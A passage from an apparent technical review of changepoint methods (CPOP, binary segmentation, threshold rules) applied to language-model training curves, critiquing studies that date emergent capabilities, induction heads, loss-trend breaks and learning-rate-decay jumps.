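Differencing is no better for finding jumps, because it turns a jump that lasts for the rest of the run into a single unusual difference. The flat stretches on either side, which normally make a jump easier to detect, no longer help. In a series of 154 checkpoints, the jump would have to exceed about $6.3\sigma$ before exact segmentation gave that difference its own segment.

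### Joined segments and CPOP

Many learning curves change slope without jumping. A natural model for them is a chain of straight lines, each starting where the previous one ends. The changepoints are the kinks where the lines meet. Some researchers have used this kind of piecewise-linear fit to estimate when induction heads emerge.

Joining the lines breaks the ordinary recursion. Optimal partitioning can normally find the best fit to the data before a changepoint once and reuse it, because nothing after the changepoint affects that fit. When the lines are joined, each segment must start at the height where the previous one ended, so the best fit to the early data may be a bad starting point for the later data.

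Suppose, for example, that the earlier series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 has a kink at the third value. Fitted separately, the first three values would put the line at height 0 there and the last three would put it at height 3, both with no error. But the line can have only one height at the kink. The best fit puts it at 0.79, with a residual sum of squares of 2.84, whereas the two separate minimum costs add up to zero.

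CPOP (Continuous-piecewise-linear Pruned Optimal Partitioning), which Maidstone and colleagues introduced for this model, solves the problem by keeping an answer for every possible height. Let $f_t(\phi)$ be the lowest total for the first $t$ values if the fitted line has height $\phi$ at position $t$. Then

$$f_t(\phi) = \min_{s,\,\phi'}\bigl[f_s(\phi') + C(s+1..t,\,\phi',\,\phi) + \beta\bigr],$$

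where the cost $C$ is the misfit of a straight line from height $\phi'$ at position $s$ to height $\phi$ at position $t$. The search works as follows.

1. For each earlier position $s$, the algorithm extends every stored solution with a straight line to $t$. The total for each solution is a quadratic function of $\phi$.
2. It compares these quadratics and drops any that is not the lowest at some height. A dropped solution can never be part of the best fit later.
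3. It also drops a solution if its lowest point is more than $2\beta$ above the lowest point of all, a rule similar to PELT's.
4. At the end of the series, it picks the height with the lowest total and reads off the kinks that belong to that quadratic.

Each quadratic in CPOP represents a complete set of earlier kinks, while FPOP needs only one curve for each possible last changepoint. Without pruning, the number of quadratics would double with every new value. In simulations with 1,000 values, an average of fewer than 20 remained after the second step. CPOP is exact but much slower than the algorithms for flat segments. In Fearnhead and Grose's timing tests, with a fixed number of kinks, its running time grew roughly as $n^{2.5}$.

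Their software reduces the work by allowing kinks only on a chosen grid of positions. In one example with 6,400 values, they first allowed a kink at every 16th value, then searched a finer grid around the 38 kinks they had found. This was between 10 and 100 times faster than the full search and found the same number of kinks, each within two positions of where the full search placed it. A log of 143,000 losses would need the same approach.

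The software also accepts a different noise variance for each value and unevenly spaced data, so an analyst can enter the actual training steps of the Pythia checkpoints or their logarithms. The default penalty is $2\log n$, the same as for flat segments.

On the 100-value ramp, CPOP reports no changepoints because one line fits perfectly. But joined lines are a poor choice for real jumps, because each jump needs two kinks with a steep segment between them. For 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 with $\beta = 3.58$ and $\sigma = 1$, two kinks give a total of 7.17, while a single sloping line gives 3.09, so CPOP would choose the line and miss a jump that flat segments find easily.

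### Why greedy detection puts a kink in the wrong place

The main weakness of binary segmentation for jumps in the mean is that it can miss pairs of changes in opposite directions. For kinks, it can fail even when both changes go in the same direction, as they usually do in a learning curve that slows down in stages.

Suppose a score rises by two points per checkpoint in the first third of a run, by one point in the second third, and then stays flat. Binary segmentation first looks for the single kink that fits best. Without noise, that kink is exactly halfway through the run, where the slope doesn't change. A kink there leaves less than half the residual sum of squares of a kink at either true position, because it splits the error evenly between the two bends. The search can add more kinks later, but it can't move the false one.

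*Change-in-velocity detection for multidimensional data* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2025) shows this failure in a simulated particle path that changes velocity 10 and 20 seconds into a 30-second recording. Binary segmentation places a changepoint between the two velocity changes.

Narrowest-over-threshold detection largely avoids the problem by favouring short intervals. Maidstone and colleagues compared it with CPOP on 600 simulated series with large changes in slope. Narrowest-over-threshold found the right number of kinks in all 600 series and CPOP in more than 99% of them, but CPOP recovered the underlying curve more accurately.

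They also tested trend filtering, which penalises the total size of the slope changes instead of their number. One sharp kink then gets the same penalty as several small ones that add up to it, so the method tends to report a cluster of kinks around each real one. In one set of series with seven kinks, it reported between 16 and 29 on average, depending on the length of the series. It can still smooth a learning curve well, as long as nobody uses its kinks to date changes in the slope.

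### Joined power laws

On logarithmic scales, a chain of straight lines represents a chain of power laws. Fearnhead and Grose fitted such a chain to spectra from models of the Atlantic Ocean to estimate how quickly the energy of the currents decays at smaller scales. Their first fit, which assumed constant noise, had too many kinks in the early part of the series, where the noise was larger. The analyst can use the residuals of a first fit to estimate how the noise varies, then run the search again. Taking logarithms of a loss curve can create the same problem, because constant noise in the loss becomes larger on a logarithmic scale as the loss falls.

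If the change from one power law to the next is gradual, a smooth formula may fit better than a kink:

$$f(t) = A\,t^{-a}\Bigl[1+(t/\tau)^{1/w}\Bigr]^{-(b-a)w}.$$

Long before step $\tau$, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and the curve falls as $t^{-a}$. Long after $\tau$, it falls as $t^{-b}$. The width $w$ determines how gradual the change is. With $w = 0.5$, the middle 80% of the change in the exponent happens between $\tau/3$ and $3\tau$, or between steps 10,000 and 90,000 if $\tau$ is step 30,000. As $w$ approaches zero, the bend becomes a kink at $\tau$.

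When the bend is wide, the fitted $\tau$ is only the middle of a long transition, but readers can easily mistake it for the date of an event because it is a single number. The formula is also harder to fit than straight lines because different combinations of $\tau$, $w$ and the exponents can give nearly the same curve. This problem is worse when there are few checkpoints near the bend.

### Transitions that take many steps

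Many skills appear in an S-shaped rise, in which a score leaves one level slowly, climbs quickly and then levels off. Such a rise has no single correct date. Suppose the score follows

$$y(t) = \frac{\Delta}{1+e^{-(t-m)/w}},$$

with the midpoint $m$ at step 50,000 and the width $w$ equal to 5,000 steps. The table gives the dates that different rules produce for this curve, without noise and with long flat stretches on both sides.

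| Rule | Step |
|---|---|
| First kink of the best fit with three joined lines | 37,000 |
| 10% of the rise | 39,000 |
| Best single jump | 50,000 |
| 90% of the rise | 61,000 |
| Second kink of the same fit | 63,000 |
| 99% of the rise | 73,000 |

The answers span 36,000 steps, and each is correct under its own rule. A circuit that forms inside the network at step 45,000 would come before the skill under the single-jump rule, but after the skill starts to appear under the 10% rule. A claim that one change preceded another therefore requires dating both by the same rule, and preferably the order should hold whether they are dated by their start, midpoint or end.

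The location of the best single jump also depends on when the run stops. If the same run ended at step 60,000, before the score levelled off, the best single jump would move from step 50,000 to about step 46,800.

Exact segmentation often splits a gradual rise into two jumps. With 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart around the rise, it adds an intermediate level once the rise exceeds about $2.8\sigma$, or 4.4 points on the 1,000-question test, and reports jumps near steps 44,500 and 55,500. Two nearby jumps in the same direction are therefore more likely to be one gradual rise than two separate capabilities.

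Evaluating more checkpoints near the change can usually show whether the score jumped or rose gradually. A jump stays between two neighbouring checkpoints however close together they are. If the rise is gradual, the new scores fall along the slope, and the analyst can report a start and an end, or a midpoint and a width, instead of one step.

### A change of slope across OpenAI's models

In November 2026, a two-segment fit to loss data drew wide attention outside statistics. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed such measurements as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and gives each model's log-perplexity, or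 average loss per token, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

The loss was plotted against each model's release date and fitted with two straight lines and a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an internal OpenAI model, so it used at most 13 points.

The break is a change of slope across models, not a jump in a training run. Each point is a separate model's result, and the horizontal axis shows calendar time instead of training steps. The scatter around the lines comes from differences in model size, data and training methods, so the noise estimates for checkpoints don't apply. The fit can date a change in OpenAI's rate of progress, but it can't show when any model gained a capability.

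Thirteen points are few for this model, which estimates a starting level, two slopes and a breakpoint, and the steep segment covers only about nine months. The ratio of 7.1 is sensitive to the earlier slope because that slope is small. If it were 0.011 or 0.033 per year instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about 14 or 5. The breakpoint date is less sensitive if both slopes are right, since raising the steep line by 0.01 would move the date by only about four weeks.

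Progress before the break also probably did not follow a straight line. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation dataset was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If METR used this dataset, the 0.08 difference between those two early models is about as large as the fitted line's whole decline from 2022 to February 2026. In that case, the loss must have fallen quickly at first and then hardly at all for a long time.

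That pattern would fit an objection raised on the forum LessWrong in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research progress. The stall would make the early line too shallow and the catch-up would make the later one too steep, so the break need not mark a lasting change of pace. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Later models could help decide between the two readings, because a catch-up should be temporary.

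The choice of horizontal axis can also produce a kink. If OpenAI suddenly started using much more computation to train each model, the loss would show a kink when plotted against the date, even if it followed one smooth power law in computation. Plotting the loss against training computation would remove that kink. A real improvement in methods would still appear as a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

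Not every metric shows a break. The loss departs from its trend, while two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis for this difference, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. In an earlier analysis of whether AI progress had accelerated, the research group Epoch AI compared a single straight trend with alternatives on four metrics. A single line fitted best for one of them, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration. This comparison is necessary before interpreting a break because a two-segment fit always follows the data at least as closely as one line.

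In December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve beside OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls over time at both companies. The levels are hard to compare, because OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase and loss depends on the text. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The timing of any change in slope is easier to compare than the levels. A break at both companies around the same date would suggest a common cause, such as better chips or AI assistance with research, while a break at OpenAI alone would be easier to explain by a stall and recovery there.

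## What have changepoint methods found in real training runs?

Few researchers have run a changepoint algorithm on the checkpoints of a language model. Two studies from 2026 did, but the changepoints they report depend more on details of the method than on any clear event in training. Most other researchers locate abrupt learning with simpler rules, which can disagree by thousands of steps on the same curve.

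### A changepoint at step 256

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information becomes readable as text passes through a model's layers. At each layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier) is trained on the layer's internal values to distinguish, for example, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Rahbar fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy across the layers, and the Ignition Index is the steepness of that curve. Before running the experiments, Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads form and then keep rising.

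To test this, Rahbar computed the index at 19 checkpoints of each of two Pythia models: all eleven up to step 512, every doubling from step 1,000 to 64,000, and the last one, at step 143,000. PELT reported one changepoint for the 410-million-parameter model, at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before it and 66.02 afterwards, an increase of 67%. PELT reported no changepoint for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

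The increase comes almost entirely from one value. The values at the ten checkpoints from step 256 onward add up to about 660. The value at step 1,000 is near 300, and Rahbar calls it a likely artefact of fitting the curve to noisy data. Without it, the other nine average about 40, close to the mean before the changepoint. If step 256 belongs to the earlier segment instead, the later mean without the suspect value is about 37. Rahbar also caps the index at 300, because a curve that is almost a step has no finite steepness. If the fit at step 1,000 hit that cap, a cap of 1,000 would have raised the later mean to 136.

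Rahbar describes the index as around 40 to 55 up to step 128, rising at step 256, peaking at step 1,000 and settling near 10 to 30 from step 4,000, with a slight recovery at the end. It therefore ended below its starting level, which can't be seen from the two reported means alone.

Rahbar reports using the ruptures library with a minimum segment length of three checkpoints, but does not give the cost function or the penalty. The cost was probably not squared error, given the result. If the last six values average about 20, the four from step 256 to step 2,000 average about 135. A split at step 256 then reduces the residual sum of squares by about 3,300, and a further split after step 2,000 reduces it by about 32,000. With squared error, an exact search with a fixed penalty low enough to keep the first changepoint would also have kept the second. A cost that also responds to changes in spread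 could favour step 256, because the earlier values are close together and the later ones range from about 10 to 300.

The missing changepoint in the larger model is just as puzzling. That model's index is between 100 and 291 at the four checkpoints from step 128 to step 1,000 and near zero from step 4,000 on, a bigger change than the one PELT reported in the smaller model.

The measurements also seem unstable. In Rahbar's main results, the finished models have an index of 173 for the smaller one and 176 for the larger. In the training series, the smaller model finishes only slightly above its low of 10 to 30, and the larger one finishes near zero. Rahbar used only 200 sentences per task for the training series, which may explain part of the difference. Until the two measurements agree, a changepoint in the series is weak evidence about the model.

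Rahbar dates induction heads to about step 2,000 and concludes that the change at step 256 came well before them. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested several Pythia models, including the same 410-million-parameter one, and found that induction appeared between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, or between steps 512 and 1,000. That is only one or two of Rahbar's checkpoints after step 256. In such a short and noisy series, the estimated location of a change could easily be off by that much.

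### Dates for 67 grammar tests

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applies two changepoint methods to a small OPT language model, which the researchers trained on 100 million words. BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammar tests, pairs each grammatical sentence with a similar ungrammatical one. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the gap in log-perplexity between the two kinds of sentence. They then looked for the training step where the gap opened.

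Comparing the average gap in the first 30% of checkpoints with the average in the last 30% divides the tests into three groups. In 34 tests the model preferred the grammatical sentences both early and late, and in 24 it preferred the ungrammatical ones both times. In the other nine, which the two methods disagree about most, it started with the wrong preference and ended with the right one.

| Group | Tests | Average step, mean-difference rule | Average step, ruptures |
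|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The paper calls its first method CUSUM, but the printed formula is only the difference between the average after position $t$ and the average before it:

$$D_t=\left|\frac{1}{n-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{n}y_i-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}y_i\right|.$$

The standard CUSUM statistic multiplies this difference by $\sqrt{t(n-t)/n}$. The weight matters because an average of one or two values is much noisier than an average of ten. In a series of 20 values with independent noise, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$ at the middle position and $1.03\sigma$ at the first. Without the weight, noise alone is more likely to produce the largest difference near an end than in the middle.

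Curvature has the same effect even without noise. If a metric rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, $D_t$ is equal at all positions, so the rule can't single out a location. $D_t$ is largest at the start if the rise slows down and at the end if it speeds up. The rule finds a clean jump between two flat levels, but learning curves often bend instead.

The individual results fit this argument. The mean-difference rule put 18 of the 67 changes at step 350 and 15 at step 1,250, the second and third checkpoints. It put another 19 at step 20,000 or later, in a run of 30,800 steps. The researchers conclude that a critical phase of structure formation culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000, but only two of the rule's 67 estimates fall in that range. The group averages of 7,351 and 5,542 are near it mostly because they combine very early and very late estimates.

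The missing weight could explain the whole disagreement about the nine late-separating tests. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, at the 20 different steps the paper mentions, and the gap changes with the square of the checkpoint number. The unweighted rule then places the changepoint at the last possible position, step 30,000, while the weighted rule places it at step 9,750. That shift of about 20,000 steps is larger than the difference of about 13,400 between the two group averages. An accelerating change is plausible for these tests, partly because the later checkpoints are farther apart. But the published numbers aren't enough to confirm that the weight is the cause, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

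The second method uses a kernel cost, which measures how similar the values in a segment are and so responds to changes in spread as well as level. The search is binary segmentation according to a footnote, but binary segmentation or PELT according to the main text. The paper doesn't report the penalty. The method's 67 estimates fall on only five different steps, all between 3,450 and 9,750. This may be because the ruptures software considers only every fifth position by default. In Rahbar's series of 19 checkpoints, the same default would leave three possible changepoints, after steps 8, 256 and 8,000.

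The researchers preferred the mean-difference rule because it separated the three groups more clearly, but that is a poor reason to trust its dates. A test joins the late-separating group only if its gap changes sign between the early and late checkpoints, so the group already tends to contain curves that are still moving late in training. The mean-difference rule, which is unweighted, then pushes the estimates for such curves towards the end. The difference between groups is statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but that doesn't make the individual dates accurate.

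The checkpoints may also come from more than one run. The appendix describes training the same configuration repeatedly with different saving intervals. If those runs did not produce identical results, switching between them would add changes that no single model went through.

### Simpler rules for the emergence point

An older rule looks for the sharpest change of slope. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used it to study how BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, learns grammar. For a metric $f$ and a chosen distance $\Delta$, the rule picks the step $t$ that maximises

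$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)].$$

This is the rise over the next $\Delta$ steps minus the rise over the previous $\Delta$ steps, so the rule marks the beginning of a rapid rise rather than its middle. Chen and colleagues applied it to a measure of how well certain attention heads followed grammatical relations between words, and to accuracy on BLiMP. In all three of their runs, the break in the attention measure came before the break in BLiMP accuracy, during a period of rapidly falling loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

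This rule is sensitive to noise because it uses only three values at a time. With independent noise, the quantity it maximises has a standard deviation of $2.4\sigma$, and the search takes the largest of many such quantities. The result also depends on $\Delta$, because a small distance picks out brief fluctuations and a large one blurs the start of the rise.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* fits a piecewise-linear function with three joined segments to the whole curve of a score for how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The segments cover the initial flat stretch, the rise and the final plateau, and the emergence point is the knot where the first two meet. Because the number of segments is fixed, the method needs no penalty for extra segments, but it would report a knot even in a flat curve.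 The researchers therefore excluded models whose scores could be due to random attention.

They used these dates to derive a law for when induction heads form. With batch size $B$ and context length $C$, the number of updates is about

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}.$$

Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and repeating six configurations with three random seeds gave similar dates. However, the correlation could be this high even if the dates were imprecise, because batch sizes ranged from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. For Pythia, which uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law predicts about step 390. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* examined Pythia models whose induction score was only 0.019 at about step 512, so the law's prediction is at least 120 steps too early. Rahbar's date for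 the same event in Pythia is about step 2,000, roughly five times the law's estimate.

Threshold rules are easier to apply, but someone has to choose what level counts as success. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* dates the jump to the first step at which the model's most likely next token is correct. This rule doesn't require the answer to stay correct at the next checkpoint, so one lucky checkpoint can make the date too early.

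The forecasting study counts the capability as having emerged when the copy advantage reaches at least 2 nats in two evaluations in a row. The copy advantage is how much better a model predicts a random sequence when the sequence repeats. In the Pythia models, it jumped from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between neighbouring checkpoints, so any threshold between those values would give the same date.

An earlier version of the study used half of each run's maximum as its threshold. In one Pythia model, a late outlier raised the maximum and therefore the threshold, which changed the date assigned to a much earlier event. A relative threshold also can't give a final date during training, because the maximum may still increase.

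The absolute threshold allowed the study to test whether the formation of a previous-token head gives advance warning of induction. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads build on them. In 30 small models trained with the same settings, induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs developed induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

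A fixed forecasting rule with intervals 300 steps wide then covered the emergence point in 10 of 10 runs under one new configuration and 9 of 10 under another. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the sign and the capability, so the rule was less portable than these results suggest. In an artificial language where previous-token heads were useful for another reason, these heads gave false alarms in all ten runs that could not learn induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time removed those false alarms.

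Thresholds on internal measurements can be just as sensitive. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks an agent that learns in phases. The agent counts as entering a phase when the distance between its behaviour and that phase's typical behaviour falls to within a chosen fraction of the maximum distance. Lowering the fraction from 0.15 to 0.085 increased the number of checkpoints between two phases by 43%. With a fraction above 0.16, the rule detected the middle phase too early.

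*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) guards against such accidents by requiring several measurements to agree. It studies models that choose which examples people should label, so its horizontal axis is the number of labels, not training steps. The method fits connected line segments to four quantities and uses BIC to choose the number of breakpoints. It counts a transition only if at least two quantities change slope at about the same place and a different quantity becomes dominant.

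Some researchers select checkpoints by eye. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, plotted grammar accuracy and the similarity of internal activity between checkpoints. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they saw a transition between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, as accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90%. They chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These were adequate for comparing the model's internal features before, during and after the transition, as they intended. But the checkpoints are too far apart to date the transition precisely, since the third comes after about 31 times as much training data as the first.

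### Several rules on one curve

An invented series shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the copy advantage, measured every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 12,000, is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 3, 6, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 9 nats. In a second version, the value at step 11,000 is an outlier of 20 nats. For the segmentation methods, the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.5 nats, so the standard penalty is $2\sigma^2\log 12 \approx 1.24$.

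| Rule | Original series | Series with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| First knot of three joined lines | 4,800 | Between 10,000 and 11,000 |
| Sharpest change of slope, one checkpoint on each side | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| At least 2 nats, twice in a row | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Half of the run's maximum | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| Largest mean difference, unweighted | After 6,000 | After 10,000 |
| Largest mean difference, weighted | After 6,000 | After 6,000 |
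| First changepoint, exact segmentation | After 5,000 | After 5,000 |
| First changepoint, binary segmentation | After 5,000 | After 5,000 |

On the original series, the dates differ by about 2,000 steps. The outlier moves four of the eight dates by 4,000 steps or more, even though the original rise is unchanged. The three-line fit fails because following the outlier up and down reduces the squared error more than following the rise. An error measure that limits the influence of outliers would help.

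Exact and binary segmentation agree on every changepoint in both series. In the original series, both methods split the rise into three jumps, after steps 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000. The outlier adds two more changepoints, after steps 10,000 and 11,000, but the first changepoint is still after step 5,000.

### A test with a known answer

Most training runs have no independent record of when a change occurred. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by training image encoders (networks that convert images into lists of numbers) on artificial images, each controlled by three known factors. At every saved checkpoint, Kakati measured readability, defined as how accurately a simple linear model could recover those factors from the encoder's output.

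In nine of the ten runs with default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly without returning to its peak. Kakati then tested whether three standard online detectors (CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley) would flag such declines using eleven signals, including the training loss, that don't require knowledge of the factors.

The detectors performed poorly. Even the best combinations of signal and detector, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. The signals were probably the main problem. Most kept improving after the onset, and eight of the eleven had consistently better values in the declining runs than in the others. Kakati cautions that other detectors might still succeed.

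Even here, the exact onset depends on a rule, which Kakati chose after inspecting most of the curves. Under this rule, a decline starts at the earliest checkpoint where readability has completed 20% of its total drop from the peak, so the onset could move later if a run continued and readability fell further. Alarms had to come within ten epochs of the onset, so a different definition could change the detection rate, but the loss would still have responded little to the decline.

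### No direct comparison of exact and greedy search

No published study appears to have compared exact and greedy segmentation on the same training metric with the same cost and penalty. The OPT study comes closest because it mentions both PELT and binary segmentation, but it doesn't report their results separately. Its comparison between the mean-difference rule and ruptures changes the cost and possibly the set of allowed positions, so it can't isolate the effect of the search. Kakati tested only online detectors.

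The evidence for choosing between the two searches on training runs therefore comes from theory, simulations and other kinds of data. A useful test would include metrics that rise and then fall back, because masking can make the two searches give different results on them. The larger Pythia model in Rahbar's study has such a series, with high values at four checkpoints and values near zero later. Running both searches on it would take almost no computation, but the result would be hard to interpret without a stated cost function and penalty.

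*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), a study outside model training, shows how to report the penalty's effect. It applies PELT to detrended measurements of how language changes in groups of AI agents. One series has 12 changepoints at the selected penalty, 22 when the penalty is divided by $\sqrt3$, and 5 when it is multiplied by $\sqrt3$. The study lists the changepoints that remain at the largest penalty and treats all of them as candidates that need support from another measurement. Rerunning PELT at different penalties would take a fraction of a second for a series of 19 checkpoints.

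## When does a jump in a metric show a jump in capability?

Before concluding from a changepoint that a model gained a capability, an analyst has to know how the test is scored and what else changed in the run. A smooth metric needs the same scrutiny because it can hide an abrupt gain.

### Scores that exaggerate a gradual change

Suppose a test asks for ten-token answers and gives credit only when all ten tokens are right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its exact-match score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.11 to 0.60.

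The scoring rule can also move the changepoint. Suppose per-token accuracy $p$ rises by five percentage points per checkpoint, from 50% at the first to 95% at the tenth. The exact-match score on ten-token answers is then 0.1% at the first checkpoint, 3% at the fifth, 20% at the eighth and 60% at the tenth. The best-fitting single changepoint is after the fifth checkpoint for per-token accuracy and after the eighth for exact match. Longer answers delay the rise further, because the model needs a per-token accuracy of 87% to get half of all five-token answers right, 93% for ten tokens and 97% for twenty.

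A small test can miss the start of the rise. At $p = 0.5$, the model answers about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

The formula assumes independent errors. If a model gets either all of an answer's tokens right or all of them wrong, exact match equals per-token accuracy, and a jump in one is a jump in the other. Measuring per-token accuracy is therefore better than inferring it from the exact-match score.

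### The mirage argument and the replies

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these abilities appeared suddenly because of the choice of metric. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-3 models did arithmetic, accuracy on longer answers improved sharply with model size, but they reported gradual improvement when they counted how many tokens of each answer needed correcting. These comparisons are between models of different sizes, but the same scoring problem arises between checkpoints of one run.

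The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the sharpness disappears, and argues that the number of wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic error. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

More seriously, partial credit can rise even when a model lacks the capability. A model can compute the last digit of a sum without carrying. If it always gets this digit right and guesses the other three digits of a four-digit answer, its per-digit accuracy is 32.5%, compared with 10% for pure guessing, but it can't add. A smooth rise in per-token accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model learned addition gradually.

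Some transitions also persist under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart on 12 datasets. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU and C-Eval (multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese) and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (maths word problems).

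For the two exams, Du and colleagues found the same threshold in the probability the model gave to the correct answer. But performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the result is closer to a change in slope than a jump.

They also used the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, but they caution that a lower score doesn't always mean better performance. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model learning any of the answers.

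*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* gives clearer evidence of jumps. It tracked the probability of the correct next token in individual examples, which stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps.

Even a real jump may be in a different capability from the one the test is named for. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model to random values. They then trained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different random resets for each mixture.

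When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or above. Guessing among four options also gives 25%, so a jump from 0% to 25% shows only that a model learned to pick one of the options. The same split appeared in the loss, so switching to a continuous metric would not have stopped someone from mistaking this jump for a gain in the capability that MMLU tests.

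### Jumps caused by the learning rate

The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. Many training runs keep it constant for most of the run and then reduce it to zero, a phase called decay or cooldown. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), for example, cooldown takes up the last 20% of training, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on validation text drops sharply during it. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) finds that the sudden drop appears in both training and validation loss and closely follows the decay.

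A simple model shows why this needs no new skill. Suppose the loss is a quadratic function of one weight, and each step uses a gradient with noise of variance $s^2$. With a small constant learning rate $\eta$, the weight keeps bouncing around the minimum, and the average loss stays above its lowest value by about

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}.$$

Halving the learning rate halves this excess once the weight's fluctuations have shrunk and steadied. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reproduces the sudden drop using a theory of convex problems, in which the loss surface is a single bowl. This result holds if the gradients stay the same size.

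Learning-rate decay can also produce jumps in test scores. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three branches from the main training run of an eight-billion-parameter model, each with learning-rate decay. The branches ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and scores rose rapidly in all three once decay began. In the next phase of training, decay began after about 10 trillion tokens, and scores rose sharply again, especially on GSM8K and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

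The three branches suggest that the scores rise whenever the developers start decaying the learning rate. An analyst who had only the scores from that last phase could easily conclude instead that the model reached a milestone at 10 trillion tokens. The improvement is real, since the model answers more questions correctly afterwards. Scores from before the decay therefore understate what the model could do after a short period of training at a lower learning rate.

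### Changes in data, restarts and test setup

Developers often change the training data when they lower the learning rate. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the decay phase uses only high-value data, including paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. A jump on one of those benchmarks could come from training on similar questions.

*MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in loss during the decay phase to a larger share of high-quality text. But the learning rate also fell to zero in this phase, so we can't separate the two causes from the loss curve alone.

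A new data mixture can lower the training loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 on web text and 1.5 on curated text. Raising the share of curated text from 10% to 30% reduces the average loss from 2.4 to 2.2. The loss on a fixed validation set would not change.

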